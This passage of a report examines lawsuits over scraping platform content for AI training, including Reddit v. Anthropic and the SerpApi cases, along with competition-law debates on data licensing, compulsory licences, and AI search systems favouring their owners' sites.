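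### When copyright law overrides a platform's terms

X Corp. sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, alleging that it had breached X's terms of use, helped others breach them and trespassed on X's servers. Trespass here means interfering with someone's equipment, and Judge William Alsup found that X hadn't alleged any real harm to its servers.

Alsup rejected the contract claim on broader grounds, holding that federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that would create a private copyright system of the kind X sought. Under X's terms, users keep the copyright in their posts and X gets a non-exclusive licence, which gives it no right to stop others from copying them. Alsup concluded that X was trying to gain that right through its terms of use, without the limits a copyright owner has to accept, such as fair use, which allows some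 copying without permission. He also repeated the Ninth Circuit's warning about information monopolies.

X's best argument was that it had paid to build and run the service and should be able to set conditions for using it. It also said it was protecting users' privacy. Judge Alsup was unconvinced, because X was willing to let others copy the same posts if they paid. His reasoning could apply to other platforms that sell licences to text they don't own, although one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts.

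The wording of the terms matters too. In January 2024 another California judge, Edward Chen, ruled against Meta because its terms did not forbid Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. Reddit's login plan would help it on this point, because anyone who collects pages from behind a login has accepted the terms and passed the kind of gate that the early rulings in hiQ found missing. But a login wouldn't answer Alsup's objection, which concerned who owned the posts.

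### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for scraping its posts to train Claude. Reddit alleged breach of contract, unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at Reddit's expense), trespass on its servers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition, but not copyright infringement. It also alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so.

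Anthropic moved the case to federal court, where copyright claims belong, arguing that the suit was a copyright dispute despite the "mere labels" Reddit had given its claims. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, intellectual property lawyer Vivek Jayaram said Reddit wanted to avoid a pure copyright fight because such claims are harder to prove. Reddit's users also own most of the copyrights, which gives the company another reason to avoid one.

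Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects a right equivalent to one that copyright gives. A claim survives if it contains an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's posts were the kind of work that copyright covers, but that all five claims had an extra element. In March 2026 she sent the case back to state court.

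She gave a different reason for each claim. The contract restricted scraping for commercial use, which goes beyond a ban on copying. The unjust enrichment claim rested on allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance. The interference claim concerned the privacy of Reddit's users, which Reddit had promised to protect, according to an April 2026 client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

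Thompson was deciding only where the case should be heard, based on allegations that Anthropic hadn't yet had to answer. Her statement that the court "finds" that the user agreement binds Anthropic is therefore not a final victory for Reddit, though it sounds like one. As Rijo explains, any doubt also counted against Anthropic, because the side that moves a case to federal court has to prove that it belongs there.

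Thompson and Alsup sit in the same federal district but reached different results on similar terms of use, partly because they asked different questions. Alsup asked whether X's claims would interfere with the overall purposes of copyright law, while Thompson compared each of Reddit's claims with the rights in the Copyright Act. Reddit also had a stronger privacy argument than X, because it says its licences require buyers to remove posts that users delete, which developers who scrape the same posts don't promise to do.

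Anthropic raised the issue again in state court through a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. The two sides argued before Judge Harold Kahn for nearly two hours on 12 August 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule.

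In 2025 two federal judges accepted fair-use defences from AI companies sued by book authors. Fair use is a defence to copyright claims and doesn't excuse a breach of contract. If Reddit's claims survive and it proves them, a platform could use its terms to forbid training that copyright law might allow.

Reddit has already lost part of this argument in New York. In its case against SerpApi and Perplexity, a federal judge held that copyright law overrode its claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, two of the claims Thompson had allowed. The New York judge saw both as complaints about copying, and held that bypassing a technical barrier didn't make them different in kind. But the scrapers there allegedly took Reddit's text from Google and never had to accept Reddit's user agreement.

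### The ban on bypassing access controls

Most of the New York case rests on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law. Section 1201 forbids bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and supplying tools for doing so. The measure must operate with the copyright owner's authority. Film studios and software companies wanted the rule to protect encrypted DVDs and programs from piracy.

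Section 1201 appeals to platforms because, in at least some courts, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone infringed a copyright after bypassing an access control. The penalties are also severe. Google sought $200 to $2,500 from SerpApi for each act of bypassing, so a million acts would cost the company at least $200 million. SerpApi has about 42 employees and revenue of a few million dollars a year.

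A robots.txt file probably doesn't qualify as such a measure. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken section 1201 by ignoring its robots.txt instructions. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which doesn't stop anyone from walking on it. SearchGuard does block visitors, and Google and Reddit each sued SerpApi for getting past it.

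On 20 July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims in California, mainly because of how Google had described its search results. Google called them compilations of public information, often accompanied by a Knowledge Panel, a box of facts and pictures that "may" contain copyrighted material. She reasoned that SearchGuard isn't protecting a copyrighted work when a results page has no copyrighted content, so she permanently dismissed that part of the case.

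The judge let Google amend its claim over the licensed images in Knowledge Panels. Google had said it held licences to show them, but hadn't alleged any terms under which the owners authorised SearchGuard to protect them. In August, Google filed an amended complaint that described licensing terms, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that version on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until 30 November to amend again or lose the case permanently. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. Google still needed to give details of the licences, copyright owners and particular content involved.

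Reddit did better in New York, although it doesn't operate SearchGuard. At the end of July, Judge Paul Engelmayer let it pursue its claims that SerpApi and Perplexity had bypassed SearchGuard to collect Reddit posts from Google's results, and that SerpApi had supplied a tool for doing so. Reddit alleges that it published a test post only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity could reproduce the contents within hours.

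Although the cases had different results, both judges held that a company can sue under the DMCA without owning the copyrights, and both found it plausible that SerpApi had bypassed SearchGuard. Reddit had a stronger case because it could point to excerpts several sentences long that were probably original enough for copyright, whereas Google had described a mixture of protected and unprotected material. Reddit could also point to its agreement with Google, which restricted how Google could use the posts and required protection against unauthorised access. Engelmayer gave this as the reason for treating the cases differently, according to Loeb & Loeb.

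SerpApi's best argument is that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human visitor may read for free. SerpApi (2026) welcomed the California ruling as a defence of public pages and the open internet. If its argument succeeds, a site can't turn an ordinary anti-bot system into a copyright barrier just by hosting some protected text. Engelmayer rejected the argument at this stage, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a home's door for residents but not for other visitors.

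Reddit's strongest point is that scraping undercuts the market for licences. Engelmayer found it plausible that SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence, as other AI companies had done, and that Reddit had lost profits as a result. But he dismissed a claim under another part of section 1201, which covers technology for getting around limits on copying. He reasoned that SearchGuard controls who can see a page, but not what they do with the text afterwards.

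If Engelmayer's approach survives later stages and appeals, a licence with Google may be worth more to a platform than the fee it receives, because the licence also helps it sue companies that scrape Google. A small repair forum that appears in Google's results but has no negotiated agreement with Google would find it harder to show that it had authorised SearchGuard to protect its users' posts. Reddit could face the same difficulty over future scraping if its agreement with Google ends without a replacement.

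## Whether platform data is a barrier to entry under competition law

Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts. A start-up that wants the same posts can try to buy a licence, scrape them and risk a lawsuit, or do without. Some competition scholars argue that having to choose among these options protects the largest AI developers from new rivals. Others see the fee as an ordinary business cost. The two groups disagree about the facts of AI markets and about what "barrier" means.

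### Barriers, foreclosure, exclusive dealing and essential facilities

A barrier to entry keeps new firms out of a market or slows their entry. Economists disagree about how much the term covers. Joe Bain, who popularised the term in the 1950s, included anything that lets established firms keep prices above cost without attracting newcomers, so a very expensive data licence could qualify. George Stigler included only costs that newcomers bear and established firms do not. Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, use a still narrower definition, under which an entry cost is a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than the proposed legal remedy would.

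Under Stigler's definition, a $60 million fee for a set of posts would not be a barrier to entry if Google and a start-up both paid it, but it would be one if Google had trained on the posts when they were free and only the start-up had to pay. Radsch describes a similar situation. She argues that large developers gathered vast amounts of unlicensed text while the law was unclear, and can now buy licences and present themselves as responsible, while smaller firms rely on text of uncertain legality.

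*From Data Myths to Data Reality* (Manne and Auer, 2024) objects to calling data a barrier to entry. Firms use data to improve their products or lower their prices, so on this view, calling data a barrier would mean calling competition itself a barrier. The objection is persuasive for data that a firm earns by attracting users, but less so for a head start gained by collecting other people's posts before anyone charged for them.

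Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or customers they need to compete. Exclusive dealing is a contract in which a firm promises not to deal with the other party's rivals. An essential facility is an input that rivals cannot do without or duplicate. A court may sometimes order its owner to share it.

Exclusive dealing, foreclosure, an essential facility and a barrier to entry can each occur without the others. A repair forum might license its posts exclusively to one developer but foreclose nobody, because three other forums cover the same faults. A second forum might foreclose a start-up by refusing to sell, with no exclusive contract. Neither forum is an essential facility if developers can compete without it. A start-up might also stay out of the market because computing power costs too much, which is a barrier under Bain's definition but has nothing to do with forums.

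### The argument that licences entrench large developers

The case against the licences rests on four premises:

- AI developers need the platforms' data to compete.
- A few owners control that data.
- Smaller developers cannot get it on workable terms.
- Competition among AI developers suffers as a result.

In an essay for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, the legal scholar Kristelia García argues that text written by people before about 2022 has become more valuable as AI-generated text fills the web. She says large developers are securing control of this text, creating a "data moat". In her account, a start-up can't match a nine-figure payment or offer a publisher early access to advanced AI tools, so its models are less capable and the market has one fewer challenger.

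The argument that platform data is a barrier to entry fails if any of its premises is false. If developers can do without the data, it matters little who owns it, and if smaller firms can buy it cheaply, a few owners can control it without harming competition.

### How much developers need the data

Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* lists large and varied data among the four inputs that developers needed in 2024, along with computing power, energy and skilled staff. Peukert (2025) stresses in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* that data can also lose its value quickly. In a field experiment with news recommendations, he and his colleagues found that personalisation stopped raising click rates after a day and a half without new data on what each reader had clicked. Forum posts usually stay useful for longer. A ten-year-old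 tip about a dishwasher may still be right, but it won't help with a model released last month.

Manne and Auer reply that each additional piece of data tends to help less than the one before, so a developer needs enough data but not necessarily the most. They point out that ChatGPT had about 207 million visitors in April 2023, while Google's chatbot, Bard, had fewer than 20 million, although Google held far more data. The comparison is good evidence that Google's private data didn't give it a decisive lead, but it does little to show that OpenAI could have managed without the platforms, because OpenAI had been training on pages recommended by Reddit users since GPT-2.

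Abbott and Marar add that the right kind of data matters more than the amount. In their example, a facial recognition system for a large American city would work better after training on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces of one sex or race. This point can also support the view that platform data is a barrier to entry, because a platform with posts that nobody else has may be harder to replace than a much larger collection of ordinary web pages.

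*AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (Abbott, 2026) argues that a data source can be valuable without being essential. A company that builds a legal assistant needs statutes, court decisions and its clients' documents more than a huge general collection of text. Many specialised products could probably do without Reddit. The developer of a general chatbot has more reason to want it, because its users ask about subjects as varied as tenancy disputes and dishwashers.

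Progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is further evidence that licensed data does not give its buyers a large advantage. Abbott cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the gap between the best closed and open models on some benchmarks shrank from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. By late 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the leading closed ones. A large advantage from licensed data should have widened the gap after the licences of 2024.

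But the makers of open models may have scraped the same posts or built on models trained on them. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 chatbot partly from elements of Meta's and Alibaba's open models. The success of open models therefore suggests that a developer can compete without licensing the posts, but not that it can compete if no model it relies on was trained on them. The experiments that removed blocked websites from small models' training data found little loss in general performance, but they don't show whether the same is true of leading models.

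### Who controls the data

Data is non-rival, meaning one firm's use doesn't use it up, so Google and OpenAI can both have copies of the same Reddit thread. Abbott argues that this makes comparisons with oil misleading, since firms can copy, license, generate and combine data in ways that change its value. A platform can still exclude others from its data by blocking access to its site. This works best for new posts, because Common Crawl and many developers already hold copies of old ones.

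Radsch thinks competition authorities focus too narrowly on who owns which dataset. Her theory of "layered data power" covers four kinds of data: what a firm collects through its own products, what it licenses, what it takes from the public web and what its models generate. A firm's power over this data comes from the archives it holds, its ability to decide who else has access, and feedback from people using its AI products, which produces new data that can improve the next version.

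Radsch calls licensed data an "amplifier" of advantages that a firm already has. On this theory, a Reddit licence matters more to Google than to a start-up, even at the same price, because Google can combine the posts with its search records and show the resulting answers to billions of people, who then produce more data. This is plausible, but Radsch does not measure how much a licence adds, and because the theory groups so many advantages together, it is hard to tell which of them keeps rivals out.

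Stucke and Ezrachi describe a similar loop between AI companies. When a start-up builds an app on another company's model, its users' requests may go to that company and help it improve. The terms of several leading developers also forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing model. A cheap Reddit licence wouldn't solve either problem for the start-up.

Ownership of text is much less concentrated than news of licensing deals suggests. Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that developers can make deals only with large rightsholders, who can't supply enough text for a leading model. The rest belongs to millions of people and small organisations. A few owners therefore control most of the text a developer can realistically license, but the large share of Common Crawl text in Meta's first LLaMA model suggests that they don't control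 most of the text developers train on.

If Sag is right, the legal rule for unlicensed text matters more to a newcomer than any one contract. If courts ruled that training on public pages is fair use, the newcomer could use nearly all the text its rivals had. If training always required permission, it could use only what it could buy from large owners, while established firms might keep models they had already trained.

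### Whether smaller developers can buy it

Peukert considers licensing costs largely fixed. A developer needs lawyers to negotiate the contract, engineers to integrate the data and staff to check compliance with the terms, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Volume discounts and early access can also favour the largest customers, even when the licence is not exclusive. He expects both sides of the market to consolidate, with a few AI firms buying from a few big data owners, and independent journalists and small forums left out.

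Stucke and Ezrachi report that the French company Mistral said it had spent about $22 million on training a model. One year of Reddit data at Google's reported price would have cost nearly three times as much. But Abbott and Marar cite an estimate that Mistral had raised $553 million by March 2024, and the same fee would take about 11% of that each year. They consider such a fee a capital cost that investors will fund if a start-up is promising. Reddit might also charge a small company much less than Google, since the small company would earn less from the posts.

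Small developers buy data in other markets. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a deal worth about $10 million over several years in which the voice company ElevenLabs was among the buyers of licensed songs, and others in which AI firms paid $1 to $4 a minute for video. They also found a stock-image library selling pictures at two to four cents each. Sellers in these markets can count the items and usually know who owns them, but a forum thread may have fifty authors, and it isn't obvious what unit to sell.

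Barnett is optimistic that licensing markets can grow. In his view, the real market failure is weak copyright, which lets AI companies take work without paying and discourages people from producing it. He argues that content industries have repeatedly found technical and contractual ways to collect payment once the law protected them. He accepts that small copyright owners can't negotiate one by one, but expects new licensing services to help. Sag doubts that any such market could cover the whole web.

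Stronger copyright would bring more sellers into the market, but it would also disadvantage newcomers by taking away the free text that start-ups can now use if they accept the legal risk. Barnett's remedy could therefore make licences easier to find while making start-ups more dependent on them.

Radsch reviewed the publicly available information and found that exclusivity between data owners and AI developers is "extraordinarily rare", though Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's deal with OpenAI as exclusive. García treats most of the big deals as exclusive, wrongly including OpenAI's licence with Reddit, which also licensed its posts to Google.

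Radsch nevertheless sees several forms of "functional exclusivity". A licence may come with credits for a particular company's cloud service, or with AI tools that the publisher builds into its own systems and then finds expensive to replace. Confidential terms make it hard for other publishers to compare offers or bargain together. These arrangements tie the seller to one buyer more than they shut out other buyers, so they are weaker evidence of foreclosure than a promise not to sell to anyone else. Radsch herself concludes that data licensed from others is unlikely to be decisive if the licences remain non-exclusive.

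### When a platform gains from exclusivity

An example can help explain why exclusive licences are rare. Suppose a platform's data affects the annual profits of two competing developers, in millions of dollars, as follows.

| Who has the data | Profit of each developer | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 16 for the holder, 7 for the other | 23 |
| Both developers | 11 each | 22 |

If the platform sells to only one developer, each will pay up to 9 to be the buyer, because the buyer earns 16 and the one left out earns 7. If it sells to both, each will pay up to 4, because a developer that refuses will earn 7 instead of 11. The platform collects 9 from an exclusive sale and 8 from selling to both, so it prefers exclusivity.

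Now suppose both developers would earn 13 with the data, perhaps because they serve different customers. Each will pay up to 6 (13 − 7) for a shared licence, so selling to both yields 12, more than the 9 from an exclusive sale.

Let E be the profit of a sole holder, L the profit of the developer left out, and B the profit of each when both have the data. An exclusive sale pays better when

E − L > 2 × (B − L), which is the same as E + L > 2B

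In words, the platform gains from exclusivity when the developers' joint profit is higher with one holder than with two.

The rule assumes that the platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and can credibly threaten to sell to the other developer. The result may change if buyers can bargain. Suppose each developer keeps half of its gain when it negotiates a shared licence, but they must still bid against each other for an exclusive one. In the second case, the platform would collect only 3 from each developer, or 6 in total, but could still get 9 from an exclusive sale. It would choose exclusivity even though the developers would jointly earn more by sharing.

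The rule also leaves out the effect on users. In the first case, sharing the data lowers joint profit by only 1, possibly because the developers compete harder and charge less. If users gain more than 1 from this, an exclusive sale benefits the platform but leaves everyone, taken together, worse off.

Platforms are most likely to sell data exclusively when developers sell nearly identical products and the data would give one of them a clear lead. Selling to several buyers makes more sense when there are many of them or they use the data differently. The image library Shutterstock sold to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple for $25 million to $30 million each, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. An exclusive buyer would have had to offer more than $100 million to match that. An exclusive buyer of Reddit's data would have had to beat the combined $130 million a year that Google and OpenAI reportedly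 pay.

These deals fit the rule but don't prove it, because Reddit's reliance on Google for visitors also gave it a reason not to sell only to OpenAI.

A platform whose data contracts are non-exclusive may sell to several large developers and still turn away a small one. If negotiating with a start-up and checking its compliance would cost more than the start-up would pay for a licence, the platform would lose money on the sale. It also has a reason to refuse if large customers would pay less once the start-up had the same data.

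### What happens to competition

US courts look for harm to competition as a whole, so injury to a start-up is not enough by itself. Barnett warns against confusing harm to competition with harm to particular competitors. Abbott and Marar think the most promising claim would be that a dominant developer bought exclusive rights to data to keep it from rivals, raising their costs. The developer could defend itself by giving a legitimate business reason for the purchase, or by pointing to a substitute that rivals could obtain at little or no extra cost.

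US courts seldom object to exclusive contracts that close off less than about 30% to 40% of a market. An exclusive Reddit deal would fall far below that threshold if the market included all the text that developers train on, but it might exceed the threshold if the market included only recent first-hand accounts of consumer products. The outcome could therefore depend on how a court defined the market, which is one reason García considers antitrust law too slow and uncertain for AI.

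A developer might also raise rivals' costs without exclusive rights. *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing* (Lemley and Noti-Victor, 2025) suggests that large AI companies may be paying for text that they could have used for free under fair use. When judges decide whether copying is fair, they consider harm to the market for the work, which can include a market for licences. Every deal helps to show that such a market exists. If courts eventually require everyone to pay, companies that can afford it may gain an advantage over smaller rivals that can't.

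The theory can explain why a company would pay for a licence without a legal duty, but so can the fresh data and legal certainty a licence provides. Google could afford to set an expensive precedent, but Digiday reports that it has made few significant deals with publishers and continues to rely on fair use.

Jing (2026), in *Fears of “Anticompetitive Acquiescence” in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, answers that content owners have little reason to sue start-ups with no money, so small firms could often ignore a legal duty to license even if one existed. This may be true of very small companies, but a start-up becomes worth suing as it grows. Barnett's list of copyright cases filed by April 2025 includes suits against Cohere, Suno and ElevenLabs, all much smaller than Google. The threat of a lawsuit could therefore arise just as a start-up begins to challenge the leaders.

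Business customers may also prefer a supplier that can protect them against copyright claims. Radsch points out that Microsoft and Google promise to cover some customers' costs if a copyright owner sues over AI output. A start-up that can't make the same promise may lose a contract even if nobody has sued it.

The market for chatbots is concentrated. Abbott and Marar cite estimates for December 2025 that give ChatGPT 61.3%, Google's Gemini 14.6% and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6%. Those three shares alone add up to an HHI of about 4,130, more than twice the level at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. But OpenAI started without a large platform of its own, and brand recognition may explain its lead better than data does.

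Many more companies compete to build models. By November 2024, according to Abbott and Marar, 17 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, which is strong evidence that data didn't keep newcomers out in those years. But most of these laboratories could use text that crawlers had collected before the recent restrictions, so we can't infer from their success how a company that starts crawling in 2026 will fare. García and Peukert worry about companies in that position.

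### Reddit as an essential facility

If a start-up can't obtain Reddit's posts, it might ask a court to order Reddit to supply them under the essential facilities doctrine, which US courts developed in cases about railways and telephone networks. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court set out four requirements. A monopolist must control the facility, a competitor must be unable to reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist must refuse the competitor access, and sharing must be feasible.

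The Supreme Court has never adopted the essential facilities doctrine. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it declined either to recognise or to reject the doctrine, and warned that forced sharing can discourage investment. A refusal to deal can still be illegal. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen lost an antitrust case after it stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. Abbott and Marar explain that plaintiffs do better when a monopolist has ended a profitable arrangement and given up short-term income to weaken a rival.

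Reddit can clearly share its data, since it already supplies Google and OpenAI. Nobody can recreate two decades of its discussions, and a new forum would struggle to attract people who already talk to each other on Reddit. Reddit also has an AI search tool, Reddit Answers, so a chatbot developer could claim to compete with Reddit.

A refusal-to-deal claim against Reddit would probably fail because it would be hard to prove that Reddit has a monopoly. A chatbot can also find first-hand accounts on YouTube, Facebook and specialist forums, and a court would have to decide that none of these was an adequate substitute. Reddit also sells licences, so it could argue that it offered terms and did not refuse access. It ended years of free API use and open crawling, which looks a little like the end of the joint ski ticket in Aspen Skiing. But Reddit has not sacrificed income, because it earns more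 by charging for its data than it did by giving it away.

A small search engine might have a somewhat better case than an AI developer. When Reddit shut out Mojeek, it gave up whatever visitors the search engine was sending it. Reddit would reply that it wanted enforceable promises about AI use, and the visitors were probably too few for their loss to be much of a sacrifice.

The European Union's test is clearer but also strict. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a dominant firm must share only if refusing would be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, the firm has no objective justification, and the input is indispensable. The claim fails if there is a substitute, even a less convenient one. When the input is intellectual property, the refusal must also prevent a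 new product that consumers want. The broadcasters in *Magill* (1995) lost because they withheld television listings that a publisher needed for a new weekly guide and could get nowhere else.

Reddit's posts are harder to classify than the television listings in *Magill*. A thread with the only known answer to a question may be as irreplaceable for that question as those listings were. But the legal test is whether a company can compete without the posts, even if its chatbot can't answer some questions. Several AI developers compete with no publicly known Reddit licence, which suggests that a refusal to license the posts wouldn't eliminate all competition.

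Anthropic is a leading developer without a known Reddit licence, but Reddit alleges that Anthropic scraped its posts. If that is true, Anthropic's success shows only that a developer can do without Reddit's permission. To decide whether the posts themselves are necessary, a court would need evidence of how Claude performs without them, and no such evidence is public.

A 2025 ruling may make it easier for AI developers to obtain access to platform data in Europe. The Court of Justice held that Google might have to let another company's app work with Android Auto, its software for car displays, even if the app could survive without that access. The strict test of indispensability didn't apply because Google had not built the system solely for its own use. A developer could argue that Reddit likewise built its API for outsiders. The developer would still have to prove that Reddit was dominant,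 and persuade a court that a ruling about connecting apps should also cover supplying billions of posts.

Neither legal system deals easily with several platforms that close off their data at the same time. As with the two overlapping repair forums, each owner could truthfully say that its site was replaceable, even if the whole group was not. A US court would normally judge each owner separately unless they had agreed to refuse access.

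### The proposed compulsory licence

García wants legislators to create a compulsory licence, which would let developers use content at a rate set by law without the owner's consent. Owners could still sign exclusive deals, but only for a limited time, such as six months. After that, any developer could use the content at the legal rate. An existing body such as the US Copyright Royalty Board, which sets rates for some uses of music, could decide the rate.

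The rate would deliberately be somewhat lower than the price the owner could negotiate in a well-functioning market. Economists call this a penalty default, an unattractive rule that encourages people to agree on something better. Only exclusive deals trigger the licence, so an owner can avoid it by selling to more than one developer.

In the earlier example, the platform preferred an exclusive sale because it brought in 9 a year, while selling to both developers brought in 8. Suppose the official rate is 2 a year for each developer. An exclusive sale would then bring in 4.5 for the first six months and 1 from each developer for the rest of the year, a total of 6.5. Selling to both from the start would still bring in 8, so the platform would do that instead.

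The proposal would do little about existing deals, because few of them are formally exclusive. A platform could offer every developer the same $60 million licence and sell it to only two without triggering the rule. Legislators could extend the rule to deals that are exclusive in practice, but they would then have to decide when a cloud discount or a high price shuts rivals out. The effect would also depend on when the six months start. If they ran separately for each new post, a start-up could train on old discussions but would always be six months behind on new ones.

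Peukert's proposal is broader and doesn't depend on exclusivity. Every qualified developer could train on copyrighted web material in return for a regulated fee, with larger companies paying more of the total. Collecting societies would distribute the money to large and small copyright owners. This would help start-ups that can't afford separate negotiations, and avoid the need to prove foreclosure after a market has become concentrated.

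Abbott opposes forcing companies to share data because he thinks officials are badly placed to decide which data is essential, what it should cost and how to protect privacy. Abbott and Marar add that a recipient may have weaker security than the company that collected the data. Abbott also argues that companies will spend less on collecting and cleaning data if they have to share it cheaply. This argument applies only partly to Reddit, whose users write the posts without pay, though Reddit pays to run the site and keep out spam.

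The privacy objection is more serious for a forum than for a newspaper archive. A compulsory licence would have to keep Reddit's rule that licensees remove deleted posts, and enforcing that rule would be much harder with hundreds of licensees than with two.

Both proposals also work better for publishers' content than for Reddit's, because they are built on copyright. A newspaper usually owns its articles and controls the archive, so one licence can cover both permission to copy the articles and access to them. Reddit controls access to posts that its users own. A compulsory copyright licence could make it lawful for a start-up to copy the dishwasher tip and send a fee to its author, but Reddit could still block the start-up's crawler. Legislators would also have to order Reddit to provide a feed and decide how much it should be paid for delivering text it does not own.

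## Platform owners that also build AI

Google licenses posts from Reddit, but it owns YouTube. This makes it vertically integrated, meaning that it owns two stages of a supply chain, in this case a platform and an AI system that uses the platform's content. A licence between separate companies usually leaves a public trace, such as an announcement, a press estimate of the fee or a line in the accounts. Within a single company, there may be no fee. Nobody outside Google knows what YouTube's videos are worth to Gemini, because Gemini's developers don't have to buy them on a market.

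X comes closest to having a price, because Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought it in March 2025 in an all-share deal that valued it at $33 billion. But that price covered the whole business, including advertising, and Musk controlled both companies.

Common ownership can save money because the platform and the AI developer don't have to negotiate with or sue each other. It also gives the owner a reason not to share the platform's data with rivals. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a developer earned $16 million a year if it alone had a platform's data, while its rival earned $7 million. If both had the data, each earned $11 million. Suppose one developer owns the platform. Sharing would cost the owner $5 million a year and bring the rival only $4 million, so no price would suit both. If each earned $13 million when sharing, the owner would lose $3 million and the rival would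 gain $6 million, so they could agree on any price between those amounts.

In this simple model, a platform owner that also builds AI refuses to share its data in exactly the cases where an independent platform would sell to only one developer. But the independent platform can sell to any developer, including a start-up, and can choose a different buyer when the contract ends, whereas the integrated owner keeps the data to itself for as long as it owns the platform.

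### What the platforms' terms allow

Most integrated owners forbid outsiders to collect content automatically without permission, which in practice rules out training on it at scale.

| Platform | Owner and its AI system | Terms for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Google, Gemini | No scraping without permission; creators may allow outside companies to train on their videos |
| X | xAI, Grok | No scraping without consent; since June 2025, developers may not use posts to train foundation models |
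| Facebook and Instagram | Meta, Meta AI | No automated collection without permission |
| LinkedIn | Microsoft, Copilot | No scraping |
| GitHub | Microsoft, GitHub Copilot | Anyone may copy public code under its own licence; the scraping rules expressly permit open research and archiving |
| Toutiao and Douyin | ByteDance, Doubao | No automated collection without permission |
| WeChat | Tencent, Yuanbao | No automated collection without permission |
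| Baidu Baike, Baijiahao and Tieba | Baidu, Wenxin | No automated collection without permission |

In December 2024, YouTube introduced a setting that lets creators permit outside developers to train AI models on their videos. The setting is off by default. Turning it on doesn't give developers copies of the videos, and YouTube's ban on scraping still applies. Google confirmed in 2025 that it trains its own models on some YouTube videos, and creators can't use the setting to refuse this.

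Since late 2024, X's privacy policy has allowed it to share posts with other companies, which may train on them unless the user opts out. A developer therefore needs the agreement of X, which now belongs to a competitor. In 2024, a judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't cover scraping by logged-out visitors. Meta has since reworded them to cover it. Meta trains its own models on adults' public posts. Courts may not enforce all of these platforms' terms, as X found when it sued the scraping company Bright Data.

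Microsoft treats LinkedIn and GitHub differently. LinkedIn forbids scraping but trains its own AI on members' profiles and posts unless they object. GitHub's public code is open to rivals, and researchers have used it to build The Stack, a training dataset that anyone can request. Programmers released much of this code under open licences, which Microsoft can't withdraw, and they often keep copies elsewhere. A platform's owner therefore can't easily exclude rivals from content that already has an open licence.

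The Chinese companies also use technical barriers. In August 2024 Baidu changed the robots.txt file of Baidu Baike, its online encyclopedia, to block Google's and Bing's crawlers. Tencent has long kept most outside search engines from indexing articles on WeChat.

### Whether AI systems favour their owners' sites

The clearest measurements come from China. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search systems and counted how often each one cited sites owned by or closely tied to its parent company. Their baseline was the share of citations that the same sites received on the other systems. If ByteDance's sites received 26% of the citations on Doubao and 2% on the other systems, Doubao's rate would be 13 times the baseline.

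The study counts four of the ten systems (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI search) as part of the English-language web, and they supplied 59% of all citations. About three quarters of the sites that ChatGPT, Grok and Google's AI search cited had English titles, as did half of those that Perplexity cited. These four would probably cite Toutiao less often than Chinese systems do, whoever owned it, which lowers the baseline and makes Doubao look more biased. The last column of the table makes the largest possible correction for this by assuming that the four never cited the owner's sites and that the baseline came entirely from the other Chinese systems.

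| System and owner | Citations to owner's sites | Same sites elsewhere | Ratio | Lowest ratio against other Chinese systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 24.4% | 1.8% | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 25.9% | 1.9% | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 14.2% | 2.3% | 6.3 | 2.3 |

All three systems cited their owners' sites at least twice as often as other Chinese systems did. The result for Doubao also fits Zhen and colleagues' finding that the Doubao app relies heavily on one domain.

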